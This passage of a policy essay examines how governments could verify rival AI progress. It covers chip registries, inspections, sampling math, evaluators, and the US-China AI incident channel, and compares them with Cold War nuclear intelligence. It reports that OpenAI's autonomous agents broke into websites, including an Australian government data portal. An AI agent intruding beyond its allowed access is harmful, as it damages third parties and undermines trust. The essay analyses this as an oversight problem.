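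*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. MIRI agrees that states would act. But a government can have a motive for sabotage without knowing when sabotage is justified, and in the paper's account states would threaten projects they "perceived" as imminent threats, which might not be real.

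False alarms would therefore be much more dangerous than the 111 that AFOAT-1 had before Joe-1. Suppose, for illustration, that a government reviews a rival's projects every month and has a 2 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that one is about to succeed. The chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce that risk but make the government more likely to miss a real breakthrough.

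### Ways to check

Verification gives outsiders evidence they could not collect on their own, and several methods could contribute to it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, one that companies in several countries could verify, because a company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead.

| Method | What it could show | How it could fail |
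|---|---|---|
| Chip registry, with checks on customers | who owns or rents computing power | smuggled or unregistered chips |
| Records kept by the chip itself | how much computing a chip did, and perhaps for which model | tampering, or makers who refuse to take part |
| Inspections of data centres | whether the equipment and its use match what the owner declared | a site that nobody declared |
| Evaluators who work inside a company | what an unreleased model can do | a model the company does not show them |
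| Intelligence collection | plans and internal test results | misreading, or no access |
| Whistleblowers | concealment | nobody willing to speak |

Records on chips would allow inspectors to check a small sample. If a forbidden training run uses a share s of the registered chips, and inspectors examine n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one chip used in the run is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. By checking 300 chips, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a run that used 10,000 of a million registered chips. This assumes that the records have not been falsified and that the run uses registered chips. China makes its own AI chips, so a registry that covered only American chips would miss sites like Horinger.

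Registries, chip records and inspections measure hardware and its use, not what a model can do. A limit on the size of training runs would be the closest equivalent to the 1963 ban, because it would restrict something outsiders have some hope of monitoring. But the reduction in computing behind GPT-5 shows how such a limit could weaken with time. If a new method cuts the computing needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the limit has to drop to a tenth as well, and the inspectors may not know about the method.

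Evaluators inside the companies would come closest to finding out what a model can do and whether a better one is on the way. A foreign government would also have to trust them, and it may not accept a report from an evaluator its rival's companies invited in.

### The Chinese-American channel

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up what the Chinese foreign ministry called "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Washington's statement called the technology "super intelligence", and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use that term, but Beijing's statement called it "AI".

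The channel could be useful after an accident. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online, broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A direct line would at least give them a way to try. Stephen Wu, an investor, says in the same article that much depends on what counts as an "incident" and who is on each end of the line.

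The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Before the summit, he had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

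Under either measure, one government might still not learn of an advance by the other. A company that quietly trains a much better model has no incident to report, and two countries can compare testing methods without revealing their results. If one government reported an advance through the channel, the other would have to decide whether to believe it, as American analysts had to with the Soviet missile claim of 1957.

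### How different is AI?

The contrast with the Cold War is easy to exaggerate. Before August 1949, American agencies knew about as little about the Soviet bomb programme as outsiders now know about a secretive AI company, and their best guess for the date of its first test was almost four years too late. AI companies also reveal much more than weapons laboratories did, because they need customers, investors and recruits. A foreign government can use the leading American models, read the companies' papers and look up the size of their data centres, while Americans in 1948 had no comparable access to the Soviet programme.

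The most certain difference is that AI can advance without an event that outsiders can record. Soviet designers needed to explode a bomb to be confident that it worked, and in 1949 American analysts used the debris to correct their forecast within weeks, without Soviet cooperation. An AI company also has to test its models, but it can do that on its own computers. Foreign analysts who have underestimated the company may continue to do so until it releases the model, somebody leaks the results, or it uses the model for something that others notice.

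OpenAI's agents were an example of the last of these. The owners of the websites they broke into could find traces on their own machines, so AI can occasionally produce evidence that outsiders can detect, much as a nuclear test produces fallout. But the agents left those traces by accident, and the next system to make an equally large advance may leave none on anyone else's computers.
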